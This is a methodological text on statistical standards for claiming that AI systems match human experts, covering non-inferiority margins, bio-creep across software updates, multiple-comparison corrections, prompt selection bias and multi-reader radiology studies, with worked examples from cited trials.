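Researchers estimate M1 from old studies, so applying it to a new trial relies on the *constancy assumption*, that the established treatment works as well there as it did in the old ones. The assumption can fail if patients, other treatments or methods of measurement have changed. With streptokinase, for example, deaths among placebo patients fell over the years as care improved, so even if the drug kept preventing the same proportion of deaths, it prevented fewer of them. The original M1 of 2.1 points would have become too large. Researchers who doubt the assumption can reduce M1, but the FDA asks them to give specific reasons and use the available data instead of automatically halving it.

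Experts' advantage over always giving the most common answer can also shrink in new cases. If the most common answer is right 78% of the time in the new cases and experts score 86%, their advantage has fallen from 14 points to 8. An AI just inside the 5-point margin then keeps about three of those eight points, less than half. If the advantage has fallen to 4 points, an AI can be inside the margin and still do worse than always giving the most common answer. Working conditions can also reduce the advantage. In the image experiment by Kang and colleagues, people scored much lower when hurried, so a margin based on unhurried people would be too wide for a study that hurries them.

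The constancy assumption is closely tied to assay sensitivity. The FDA says a non-inferiority trial has assay sensitivity if a placebo group, had there been one, would have done worse than the established drug by at least M1. To judge this, the agency looks for past trials in which the drug regularly beat placebo, and a new trial that resembles them and is carefully conducted. For some conditions, including depression and insomnia, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish a working drug from a placebo, so a finding that two drugs perform alike may be uninformative. The same is true of a finding that an AI matches experts on cases so ambiguous that the experts barely beat guessing.

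Unlike drug researchers, researchers who study AI can always include the equivalent of a placebo group, because scoring the most common answer on the same cases harms nobody and takes almost no effort. They can then test whether the experts beat guessing, whether the AI beats guessing, and whether the AI is within M2 of the experts. If the experts' advantage over guessing turns out to be well below M1, the margin is no longer justified, and the researchers should say so rather than choose a new margin after seeing the data.

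The fixed-margin method provides some protection when constancy fails slightly, because it is cautious twice over. It takes the experts' advantage from the low end of one interval and the AI's deficit from the high end of another. The *synthesis method* instead combines both uncertainties in one calculation. Suppose a new study finds that the AI is 3 points less accurate than the experts, with a standard error of 1.5. Its interval reaches −5.9, so the AI fails at a margin of 5. The synthesis method asks directly whether the AI keeps half of the experts' advantage:

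- estimate: −3 + (0.5 × 14) = 4 points
- standard error: √[1.5² + (0.5 × 2.04)²] ≈ 1.81 points
- lower end of the 95% interval: 4 − (1.96 × 1.81) ≈ 0.4 points

Here 2.04 is the standard error of the 14-point advantage. The result is above zero, so the AI passes. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European Medicines Agency objects that the synthesis method has no built-in protection against a change in the comparator's effect. It also objects that the method never produces a margin on the scale of the outcome, so doctors have no margin to judge on clinical grounds.

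A trial can also lack assay sensitivity because the two groups received nearly the same thing. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* (Larsson, Valadkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of whether intensive care units can safely do fewer routine blood tests and chest X-rays. If staff go on testing as before, deaths will be similar whether or not less testing is safe. Larsson and colleagues therefore decided in advance to call the result inconclusive unless testing falls by at least 5%. In trials where clinicians are free to ignore the AI, researchers could likewise call the result inconclusive unless a minimum share of decisions followed it.

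### Other ways to set a margin

Most researchers don't derive their margin from the comparator's effect. Many rely on expert opinion, which they need anyway for M2, but readers can't tell whose opinion it was or how the experts reached it. Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials*, found published margins justified only by phrases such as "deemed appropriate". They point out that agreement among three clinicians at one hospital is different from agreement among 20 at several, and suggest that researchers formally survey a large group. Some statisticians would rather drop M2. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, commented on the FDA's 2010 draft that the choice of a fraction to preserve was subjective and probably often "not well-understood". It preferred the standard for placebo trials, an effect greater than zero. That may be defensible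 for licensing a drug, but for a parity claim the AI would only have to beat guessing.

An even simpler method is to use a conventional margin. Antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 points, and the FDA can justify a 10-point margin for deaths from bacterial pneumonia. In two large studies from the years when antibiotics were coming into use, 31% and 41% of untreated patients died, against 5% to 17% of treated ones, so a loss of 10 points would still leave a large benefit. That reasoning doesn't carry over to a task where experts beat guessing by 10 points, because the same loss would leave no benefit. The European Medicines Agency wrote in its older *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* that "no rule can be provided that covers all clinical situations".

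Researchers often settle on a margin because a narrower one would need too large a trial. Larsson and colleagues chose a margin of 3 percentage points for deaths within 30 days, where about 18% of patients normally die. They write that a margin of 1 or 2 points would need a trial several times larger, and that hospitals are already cutting back on tests outside any trial. They also cite two recent intensive care trials with margins of 4 and 5 points, and argue that cutting only unneeded tests is unlikely to kill anyone. If the true effect were exactly at their margin, they report, there would be about 670 extra deaths among the 22,428 admissions they expect. Few researchers express a margin so concretely. In an AI study, the equivalent would be the number of extra missed tumours or wrongly failed students per year.

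Regulators differ somewhat on how much feasibility should count. The FDA acknowledges that trials of heart drugs rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's effect, because stricter trials would be impracticably large. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. Its draft says that researchers should admit when no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, and that picking an arbitrary margin they can achieve is bad practice. The FDA also allows a wider margin if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer side effects, while the European draft doesn't allow one for advantages that researchers only assume, and advises testing these separately. Savings in money and time are the usual argument for replacing human judges, so on the European view a team that wants a wide margin for this reason should first measure the savings.

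*Standardised effect sizes* express the margin in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, so that researchers can use one number for any task. But the margin's size in marks then depends on how much the scores vary. A margin of 0.3 standard deviations is 3 marks if essay grades have a standard deviation of 10 marks, and 6 marks if they have one of 20. Careless marking increases the spread, which widens the margin in marks and makes the test easier to pass. A teacher can also judge whether a loss of 3 marks is acceptable, but would find it hard to judge a loss of 0.3 standard deviations.

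The choice between absolute and relative margins matters most when error rates vary. If experts get 16 cases in a hundred wrong, a 5-point absolute margin allows the AI up to 21 errors, about 31% more. On easier cases, where experts get 4 wrong, the same margin allows 9, more than twice as many. A relative margin of 31% would allow about five errors on those easier cases, but more than 52 on hard cases where experts get 40 wrong. Relative margins can also be described selectively. If an AI is right 79 times when experts are right 84 times, it makes 31% more errors but gives only 6% fewer correct answers. The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, for example, used a margin of 20%, which readers can interpret only if they know which rate the percentage applies to.

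In heart disease trials, the FDA has usually found that relative effects change less than absolute ones between studies. Suppose a drug always prevents a quarter of treatment failures. Where 80% of untreated patients fail, it prevents 20 failures per hundred patients, and where 20% fail, it prevents 5. Researchers who applied the first setting's absolute M1 of 20 points to the second would have a margin four times the drug's whole effect. Researchers would have to check for each task whether the ratio of expert errors to guessing errors is similarly stable.

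Finally, a margin can come from variation among people, on the grounds that an AI should count as equivalent if it differs from an expert by no more than experts differ from each other. Some tests for replacing human annotators compute their margins from annotator disagreement. But worse experts produce a wider margin. If three experts score 90%, 84% and 78%, the average is 84% and the furthest from it is 6 points away. Adding a careless fourth who scores 64% lowers the average to 79%, and the furthest is now 15 points away. If that distance is the margin, the score an AI has to beat falls from 78% to 64%, so an AI that is worse than guessing could pass if guessing scores 70%.

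### What published trials do

Rehal and colleagues reviewed 168 articles on non-inferiority trials in leading medical journals from 2010 to 2015. Almost all reported the margin, but only 45% justified it, even though the reviewers counted any attempt as a justification. Sengul, Escobar and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Inferiority Trials*, later examined 823 trials published in 2014 and 2019 in journals of every kind. In the column on the comparator's effect, the first review's figure counts articles that based the margin on past findings, while the second's counts trials that stated how much of the effect the margin would preserve.

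| Review | Trials | Justified the margin | Linked it to the comparator's effect | Concluded non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehal and colleagues, 2010–2015 | 168 | 45% | 8% | 79% |
| Sengul and colleagues, 2014 | 316 | 37% | 3% | 78% |
| Sengul and colleagues, 2019 | 507 | 57% | 5% | 79% |

Justifications became more common, partly because the share of researchers who referred to patients' values rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 21% in 2019. The average absolute margin hardly changed, going from 11 points to 10. Almost no researchers reported how much of the established treatment's benefit would remain at the margin, which readers need to know to judge whether the margin is too wide.

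Some researchers justified their margin in the trial protocol but not in the article. For trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes protocols, the share with a justification rose from 31% to 64% when Rehal and colleagues also read the protocol. The worst-reported trials found non-inferiority less often than the others (62% against 73% to 86%), although Rehal and colleagues had expected the opposite. The high success rate overall may partly reflect which trials get published.

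*Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results* (Pong, Fowler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the size of the margin affects clinicians' acceptance of a trial's result. The study randomly gave each of 106 clinicians one of nine invented summaries of a trial comparing 7 days of antibiotics with 14 in critically ill children with bloodstream infections. In every summary, more children died after the shorter treatment, but the result met the non-inferiority criterion. With a margin of 5 points, 73% of clinicians accepted the result as a reason to shorten treatment. With 10 points, 79% did, and with 20 points, 44% did.

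The clinicians reacted to a very wide margin but didn't distinguish between margins of 5 and 10 points, and almost half accepted a margin that allowed up to 20 more deaths per hundred children. Their answers didn't depend noticeably on whether 5%, 10% or 15% of children died after the longer treatment, although a 20-point increase from 5% would be a fivefold rise. The survey was small and covered one scenario, and each summary included an estimated difference and its interval, which may have influenced the answers. Still, the survey gives researchers little reason to expect that readers will correct for a loose margin themselves.

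### Bio-creep

A narrow margin can also have the same effect as a wide one if it is applied repeatedly. Suppose an AI scores 84%, the same as the experts in the earlier example, and its developer may release any update that is non-inferior to the current version at a margin of 3 points. If each of five updates is just under 3 points worse than the version before it, each update meets the standard, but the AI ends at about 69%, below the 70% that guessing achieves. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*.

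The full 15 points is a worst case, because the test rejects 97.5% of updates that are 3 points worse. But if each study is just large enough to give an equally accurate update a 90% chance of passing, an update that is 1 point worse will pass about 58% of the time. A developer that releases often could lose several points this way without intending to.

The problem is more pressing for software than for drugs, because a developer can produce a new version every month. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the FDA proposed letting companies update approved medical software under rules the agency had agreed beforehand. They assumed that a company could submit any change, including harmful ones, and compared rules for approving changes. They counted an update as acceptable if it was non-inferior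 on every measure and better on at least one.

That requirement to improve something doesn't stop the decline. Feng and colleagues report that ContaCT, a program that flags suspected blockages in the brain's large arteries, has 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). With a margin of 3 points, a hypothetical update to 84% sensitivity and 89.1% specificity would be acceptable because specificity has risen. A second update to 84.1% and 86.1% would also be acceptable because sensitivity has risen. After both updates, the program would be 2.9 points worse on each measure.

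One simple rule in the study, which Feng and colleagues call *Reset*, compares each update with the currently approved version, so it allows this kind of decline. Another simple rule, *Baseline*, compares every update with the version that was first approved. The argument for Baseline is that it keeps losses from accumulating. The second update above would fail under this rule because it is worse than the original on both measures.

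Baseline doesn't protect improvements made after the first approval. If the program in the first example rises from 84% to 90%, a later version could drop to just above 81% and still be within 3 points of the original. Feng and colleagues note that Reset, by contrast, encourages continued improvement. Neither rule limits the number of mistaken approvals over time. A company that submits 20 unacceptable updates, each with a 2.5% chance of passing, has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass if the tests are independent.

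In the simulations, accuracy regularly deteriorated under rules that didn't control the error rate across the series of tests. Feng and colleagues designed two rules that do. These compare each candidate with the pool of previously approved versions, not only the first or the latest, and spread a limited risk of error across all the tests. They greatly reduced bio-creep and approved beneficial updates almost as often as the other rules. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, which hospitals can't count on. The rules also need a steady supply of new cases with reliable answers.

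Even when every later version is compared with the same original, the original's own margin adds to the permitted loss. If the first version was accepted as up to 5 points worse than the experts, and later versions may be up to 3 points worse than the first, the total permitted loss is 8 points. In the example where the experts' advantage may be as small as 10 points, that leaves 2 points. A developer that wants to keep claiming parity with experts has to keep the sum of the two margins within M2 or compare the updated system with experts again.

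## Correcting for many comparisons

A developer that submits enough poor updates will eventually get one approved by luck. The same problem can arise within a single study, because researchers usually make more than one comparison. Statisticians call this *multiplicity*. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) illustrates it with a drug that doesn't work. If researchers test one outcome, they have a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug helps. With three independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 7%, and with ten it is about 22%. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the *family-wise error rate*.

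### Where the extra comparisons come from

Researchers may test several AI models, prompts, tasks and outcomes. They may also split the results by subgroup, such as patients' age, compare the AI with each human reader separately, or rerun the analysis as new cases arrive. For example, testing five models with four prompts each on sensitivity and specificity in three age groups gives 120 comparisons. ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasting systems, has 527 entries.

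Whether multiple comparisons need a correction depends on how the claim combines them. Suppose researchers compare software with 11 radiologists one at a time. If they claim that it is non-inferior to every radiologist, all 11 tests have to succeed, so extra tests make the claim harder to establish and no correction is needed. If they claim that it is non-inferior to at least one, they have 11 chances to succeed by luck, so they need a correction. The second claim is also weak, because the software only has to be non-inferior to the worst radiologist.

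### Why the same correction can help or hurt a parity claim

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Suppose an AI judges 820 of 1,000 cases correctly and people judge 860 of another 1,000 correctly. The AI's accuracy is 4 percentage points lower, with a standard error of about 1.64 points. The ordinary test for a difference gives p ≈ 0.015, so the AI is significantly worse. A non-inferiority test gives p ≈ 0.007, so the AI is also non-inferior at a margin of 8 points.

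Now suppose the researchers tested 20 AIs, including this one. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for the ordinary test from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the threshold for the non-inferiority test from 0.025 to 0.00125. Neither result is significant any more. The correction therefore lets researchers claim parity if they infer it from a non-significant difference, but stops them from claiming it if they have to show non-inferiority.

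*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small language models on 1,497 questions. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly. With the correction, only 3 did, so the number of apparent ties rose from 10 to 12 although no answer had changed. The correction was appropriate because it guards against unsupported claims that one model beats another, but the two extra ties are not evidence that the models in those pairs are equally good.

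Bonferroni's stricter threshold guards against false claims of non-inferiority. Suppose that all 20 systems are worse than people by exactly Δ, so none should pass. If the tests are independent and each uses a 2.5% threshold, the chance that at least one system passes is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Bonferroni's correction lowers that chance to just under 2.5%.

The tests are usually not independent, because the systems judge the same cases and are compared with the same people. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests, and Bonferroni's correction reduced the 19% to 4%. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false passes, which is still 0.5 among the 20 inferior systems, but it tends to concentrate them in fewer studies.

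Researchers have to check that their software makes the correction. JMP's *Equivalence Test Reports* (2025), part of the manual for a statistics program, warns that its equivalence and non-inferiority tests don't adjust for multiple comparisons.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose researchers test five AI systems for non-inferiority, with a permitted error rate of 0.025. The table gives each system's p-value and its threshold under three procedures.

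| System | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.005, passes | 0.00500, passes | 0.005, passes |
| B | 0.006 | 0.005, fails | 0.00625, passes | 0.010, passes |
| C | 0.012 | 0.005, fails | 0.00833, fails | 0.015, passes |
| D | 0.022 | 0.005, fails | not tested | 0.020, fails |
| E | 0.200 | 0.005, fails | not tested | 0.025, fails |

Without a correction, A to D would pass. *Bonferroni* divides 0.025 by five and applies the result to every system, so only A passes.

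*Holm's procedure* starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.025/5. If that system passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.025/4, then the next with 0.025/3, and so on. The procedure stops at the first failure, so A and B pass. Like Bonferroni, Holm controls the family-wise error rate however the tests are correlated, and it never passes fewer systems.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the system at rank i a threshold of 0.025 × i/5. It finds the largest p-value within its threshold and passes that system and every system with a smaller p-value. Here that is C, so A, B and C pass. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.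 The alternative annotator test, which checks whether a language model can replace human annotators, uses the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which is valid under any correlation.

The false discovery rate is a weaker safeguard for a hospital that wants to buy one particular system, because it covers the list of successes as a whole. Researchers can help a doubtful system pass by adding easy comparisons. If they add 15 tests that are almost certain to succeed, such as comparisons with untrained readers, D moves to rank 19 of 20. Its threshold becomes 0.02375, so it passes with the same data.

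With any of these procedures, researchers have to count every test they ran, including those they don't report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between adjacent models. The ranking implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so the paper applies Holm's procedure to all 36. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are no longer significant.

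Researchers can also correct the confidence intervals, which makes the effect on a parity claim easy to see. For 20 non-inferiority tests, Bonferroni's correction replaces each 95% interval with a 99.75% interval, which must lie entirely above −Δ. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, with a per-test threshold of 0.00127 instead of 0.00125. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction for these intervals when a study has fewer than 100 cases.

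### Testing in a fixed order

Researchers can avoid dividing the error rate if they set the order of the tests beforehand. Each test uses the full 0.025, and testing stops at the first failure. If the researchers had planned to test the five systems in order from A to E, A through D would have passed. If they had put E first, none would have passed. The FDA warns that the best order is often impossible to know in advance.

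*Gatekeeping* applies the same idea to groups of tests. A team could require its software to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity across all patients before testing any age group, then use Holm's procedure across the age groups. If the software fails either overall test, the team can't claim non-inferiority for an age group where it happened to do well.

### When sensitivity and specificity must both pass

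Outcomes are *co-primary* when a claim requires all of them to succeed. They need no correction, for the same reason that TOST needs none. If an AI falls short on sensitivity, the claim can be wrongly accepted only if the AI passes the sensitivity test by mistake, and adding a specificity test can't make this more likely.

Requiring a study to pass on both sensitivity and specificity reduces its power. If each test has 90% power and the two are independent, the chance that both pass is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Independence is reasonable here because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease and specificity only on those who don't. To have a 90% chance of passing both, the study needs about 95% power for each, which takes roughly 23% more cases.

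The FDA doesn't let drug companies recover the lost power by loosening the threshold for each outcome to 0.06 or 0.07, because this would weaken the evidence on each one. Makers of generic drugs also lose power, since many regulators require equivalence in both the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak level. In *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025) recover some of it by adjusting TOST, whose true error rate can be well below its nominal one. They raise the nominal rate just enough to bring the true rate up to the intended level.

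Some claims combine both kinds of requirement. Feng and colleagues' standard for software updates requires an update to be non-inferior on every measure, which needs no correction, and better on at least one, which does need correction because it gives the developer several chances to succeed. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (2023) derives an adjusted threshold for this combination.

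### From non-inferiority to superiority

Researchers who have shown that an AI is non-inferior can then test whether it is better than people, without correcting for the second test. If the AI is really worse by Δ or more, both claims are false. But a confidence interval that lies above zero also lies above −Δ, so researchers can't show superiority without also showing non-inferiority. The chance of any false claim is therefore the chance of wrongly showing non-inferiority, which is at most 2.5%. If the AI is worse by less than Δ, or exactly as good as people, only the superiority claim can be false, and the chance of wrongly making it is also at most 2.5%.

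For a single outcome, the FDA accepts a test of non-inferiority followed by a test of superiority, both at the full error rate. With a second outcome, researchers who have shown non-inferiority on the first could next test either superiority on the first or non-inferiority on the second. Testing both at the full error rate would give them two chances of a false claim, so they have to run the tests in a fixed order or split the error rate between them.

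Researchers can also move in the other direction, from a failed superiority test to a non-inferiority test, but only if they set the margin beforehand. Otherwise they could look at the confidence interval and choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

### Checking the results as cases arrive

Suppose a team plans to collect 2,000 cases and tests for non-inferiority after every 400. If the AI's true deficit is exactly Δ and the team uses a threshold of 0.025 each time, the chance of at least one false pass is about 7%. *Group-sequential* designs reduce this to 2.5% by setting a stricter limit for each test. The two best-known sets of limits, both from the 1970s, work as follows for five tests.

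| Cases judged so far | Pocock limit for p | O'Brien-Fleming limit for p |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0079 | 0.000003 |
| 800 | 0.0079 | 0.0006 |
| 1,200 | 0.0079 | 0.0042 |
| 1,600 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 |
| 2,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0207 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but a team that continues to the end must meet a threshold much stricter than 0.025. O'Brien and Fleming's limits make early success almost impossible but keep the final threshold close to 0.025. A team that can't predict when it will analyze the data can use an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the 2.5% false-positive rate it may use by the time a given share of the cases has arrived.

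These limits don't help if the team treats a non-significant difference as parity, because the team can then stop at the first look, when the test is least likely to detect a real gap.

### Picking the best prompt after seeing the scores

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 200 cases, and the AI's true accuracy is 80% with every prompt, while people's is 86%. Each of the AI's scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the errors are independent across prompts, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average, so a real deficit of 6 points will look like a deficit of about 1. Prompts for the same model usually lead to many of the same errors, which reduces the inflation, but choosing the highest score still biases the result in the AI's favour. A non-inferiority test run only for the best prompt, on the same 200 cases, would not account for the other 19 attempts.

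Such selection can be unintentional. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. They concluded that models and people are "observationally equivalent". In the seven studies where people agreed with each other most, their agreement averaged 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model. The main analysis sets no margin, so it doesn't establish whether the largest shortfall, 0.14, is acceptable.

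Nakamura and colleagues also advise researchers to run a pilot and drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. This is a sensible way to choose an annotator. But if researchers then cite the same pilot as evidence of parity, the remaining models will look better than they are, because some stayed in by luck.

### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

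The largest measurement comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 annotation tasks and 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. They counted a result as wrong if its significance or direction differed from the result with human labels. The error rate averaged about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

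By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could get a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. With the full set of models, a researcher could also reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases.

These figures need some caution because the human labels are themselves a sample, and two analyses with nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common near that threshold. The best models they tested were also from the GPT-4o generation, well behind current ones. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, explained almost none of the variation in errors. No style was reliably safe, but changing the wording could still change an individual conclusion.

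*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) re-analysed a trial of a school literacy programme, replacing the human essay graders with each of eight models. The models' grades gave estimated benefits of 0.19 to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the human grades. The model whose scores correlated best with the human grades did not give the closest estimate. In a second re-analysis, of a study of how Russian state television reports economic news, two of the eight models reversed the original finding. A model can therefore agree well with people overall and still change a study's conclusion if its mistakes affect one comparison group more than another.

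Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that with one prompt a model labelled 37.1% of texts about abortion as opposing it, and with another prompt the same model labelled 53.9% that way. The share in the human labels was 67.5%.

More reassuringly, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent medium and large models performed similarly, and that prompting techniques mattered little compared with clear rules for classifying texts. When they clarified the rules for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Some of the variation that earlier studies attributed to models may therefore come from vague instructions. But similar levels of agreement don't guarantee similar conclusions, as the essay grades show.

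### Held-out cases and pre-registration

The most direct remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of cases and test the winner once on another. In the example with 20 prompts, the winner's expected score falls from 85% to 80% on new cases, and the full deficit reappears. The new cases can be used only once, because if the AI fails and the team revises the prompt and tests it on the same cases, it is selecting on them too. A team that can't get new cases can instead count all 20 prompts as tests and correct for them.

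*Pre-registration* means publishing the hypotheses, margin and analysis before collecting the data. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that write code, combined it with exploration. Two unplanned comparisons gave p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Both would have survived a correction for all ten possible comparisons, but the study used them only to suggest hypotheses. It then tested each hypothesis only once, in a new pre-registered test. The new tests used fresh answers to the same tasks, so they couldn't show whether the effects hold for other tasks.

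Pre-registration works less well when the AI already exists, because researchers can try every prompt privately and then register the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their prompts and analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find: labelling peer reviews written before public chatbots existed as human or AI-generated, and judging which of two consecutive days of food logs had fewer calories. When settings produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs. In their own pre-registered test, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

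Chance probably explains part of this success. In the food task, a false effect meant choosing the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs, and a model that guessed at random would do so about 31% of the time. It would fail to repeat the result 69% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Their method also fits a parity claim only loosely, because a hospital wants to know about the AI it plans to use, not the next one. Testing that AI on new cases is usually the better safeguard.

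### Screening and confirmation

Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should always correct for multiple comparisons. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, respond to two statisticians who advise using informal judgment instead of formal corrections. Greenland and Hofman accept that skipping formal corrections can be defensible when an analysis addresses one focused question. The FDA requires no adjustment for exploratory outcomes because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. But *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls it unacceptable to interpret uncorrected results from a search through many variables without a clear justification.

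Researchers also disagree about which tests belong together. According to *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, some statisticians see no need to correct when a trial compares several distinct treatments with one control group, since separate trials of the same treatments would need no correction. Others would correct for several doses of one drug but not for different drugs. By that reasoning, five prompts for one model need a correction because they resemble five doses, while five companies' products may not, because each could be a separate question. The argument for leaving the products uncorrected fails if the researchers claim that "AI matches doctors" because one of the five passed.

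When researchers only want to find promising systems, a correction makes them discard too many good ones. For example, if a study tests 20 systems that are all as accurate as people, with a margin of 5 points and 1,072 cases per group, each system has a 90% chance of passing an uncorrected non-inferiority test but only about a 59% chance with Bonferroni's correction. The study would then discard about eight good systems instead of two. Researchers could instead screen without a correction and test the systems that pass again on new cases. A system that is truly 5 points less accurate than people has at most a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both tests. Across 20 such systems, the chance that any of them passes both is about 1%.

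## Reader studies: AI and clinicians judging the same cases

Most comparisons of AI with clinicians are *reader studies*. Researchers collect stored cases, such as scans, with correct answers known from biopsies or later follow-up. Several clinicians, the *readers*, and the AI judge the same cases, and the researchers score both against the known answers, called the *reference standard*. The design is cheap, puts no patient at risk and produces paired data. However, the clinicians work outside their normal conditions, often without the patient's history or a colleague to ask.

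Readers usually rate how suspicious each case looks on a short scale, and the AI gives it a numerical score. A threshold turns either into a yes or no. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so many studies report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

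### Cases and readers are both samples

A hospital wants to know how the AI compares with clinicians in general on patients in general. The study tests only a sample of each, so different cases or readers would have changed the result.

Suppose an AI and five doctors judge the same 400 cases, and the AI's accuracy equals the doctors' average. If the choice of cases were the only source of chance error, the standard error of the difference in accuracy might be 2 points. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −3.9 to +3.9 points, and the AI would be non-inferior at a margin of 5 points. But doctors differ in skill. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of five doctors has a standard error of 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. Variances add, so the combined standard error is √(2² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.3 points. The interval widens to ±6.6 points, and the study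 no longer shows non-inferiority.

| Doctors | Cases | Error from cases (points) | Error from doctors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2.0 | 2.7 | ±6.6 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1.0 | 2.7 | ±5.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.3 | ±4.7 |
| 62 | 400 | 2.0 | 0.8 | ±4.2 |

Quadrupling the cases doesn't let the study with five doctors support a claim about the profession, because more cases provide no information about the doctors who didn't take part. The narrow interval of ±3.9 is still valid, but only for judging whether the AI is non-inferior to those five doctors.

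*Multi-reader multi-case* analysis estimates the error from the choice of readers and the error from the choice of cases. In the simplest design, every reader judges every case. One common method, the jackknife, leaves out one case at a time and recalculates each reader's score. If leaving out a hard case raises everyone's score, that shared change measures the error from the choice of cases. Differences between readers too large for case error to explain reflect differences in skill. A third component, one reader's lapse on one case, shrinks as the researchers add readers or cases. The non-inferiority test then uses the combined standard error. Software that always gives the same answer to the same scan adds no reader error, since the hospital would be using that exact software, but a language model whose answers vary from run to run adds some.

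The analysis treats the readers as a random sample, although they are usually volunteers, and it needs enough of them to estimate how much readers differ. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer*, three radiologists read the scans of 105 men. The study compared a shorter MRI scan read with AI help against the full scan read without it, so it tested radiologists and software together. The AUROC was 0.03 higher with AI, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.08. This met the study's non-inferiority margin of 0.05. Readers with low or medium experience gained most. A different three radiologists could easily have changed the average, and three people give only a very rough estimate of how much radiologists vary.

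### A panel of readers and routine practice

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger panel, with 62 radiologists from 20 countries. Their task was to find clinically significant cancer, which excludes the lowest-risk tumours. They read 400 scans, with a median of 18 radiologists per scan, and used PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale of suspicion. The reference standard combined biopsy results with at least three years of follow-up.

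The researchers set a margin of 0.05 on the AUROC and planned to test for superiority if the AI proved non-inferior. The margin is fairly strict, because an AI just inside it would keep about 85% of the panel's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. The AI scored 0.91 and the panel 0.86. The lower end of the interval for the difference was +0.02, so the AI was both non-inferior and superior. At the panel's sensitivity of 89.4%, the AI would have raised roughly 56 false alarms instead of 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer.

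Saha and colleagues also compared the AI with the readings that hospital radiologists had made when the patients were treated. Those radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. On all 1,000 test cases, with the AI's threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the AI and 69.0% for the radiologists. The AI therefore did not have the clear advantage over these radiologists that it had over the panel.

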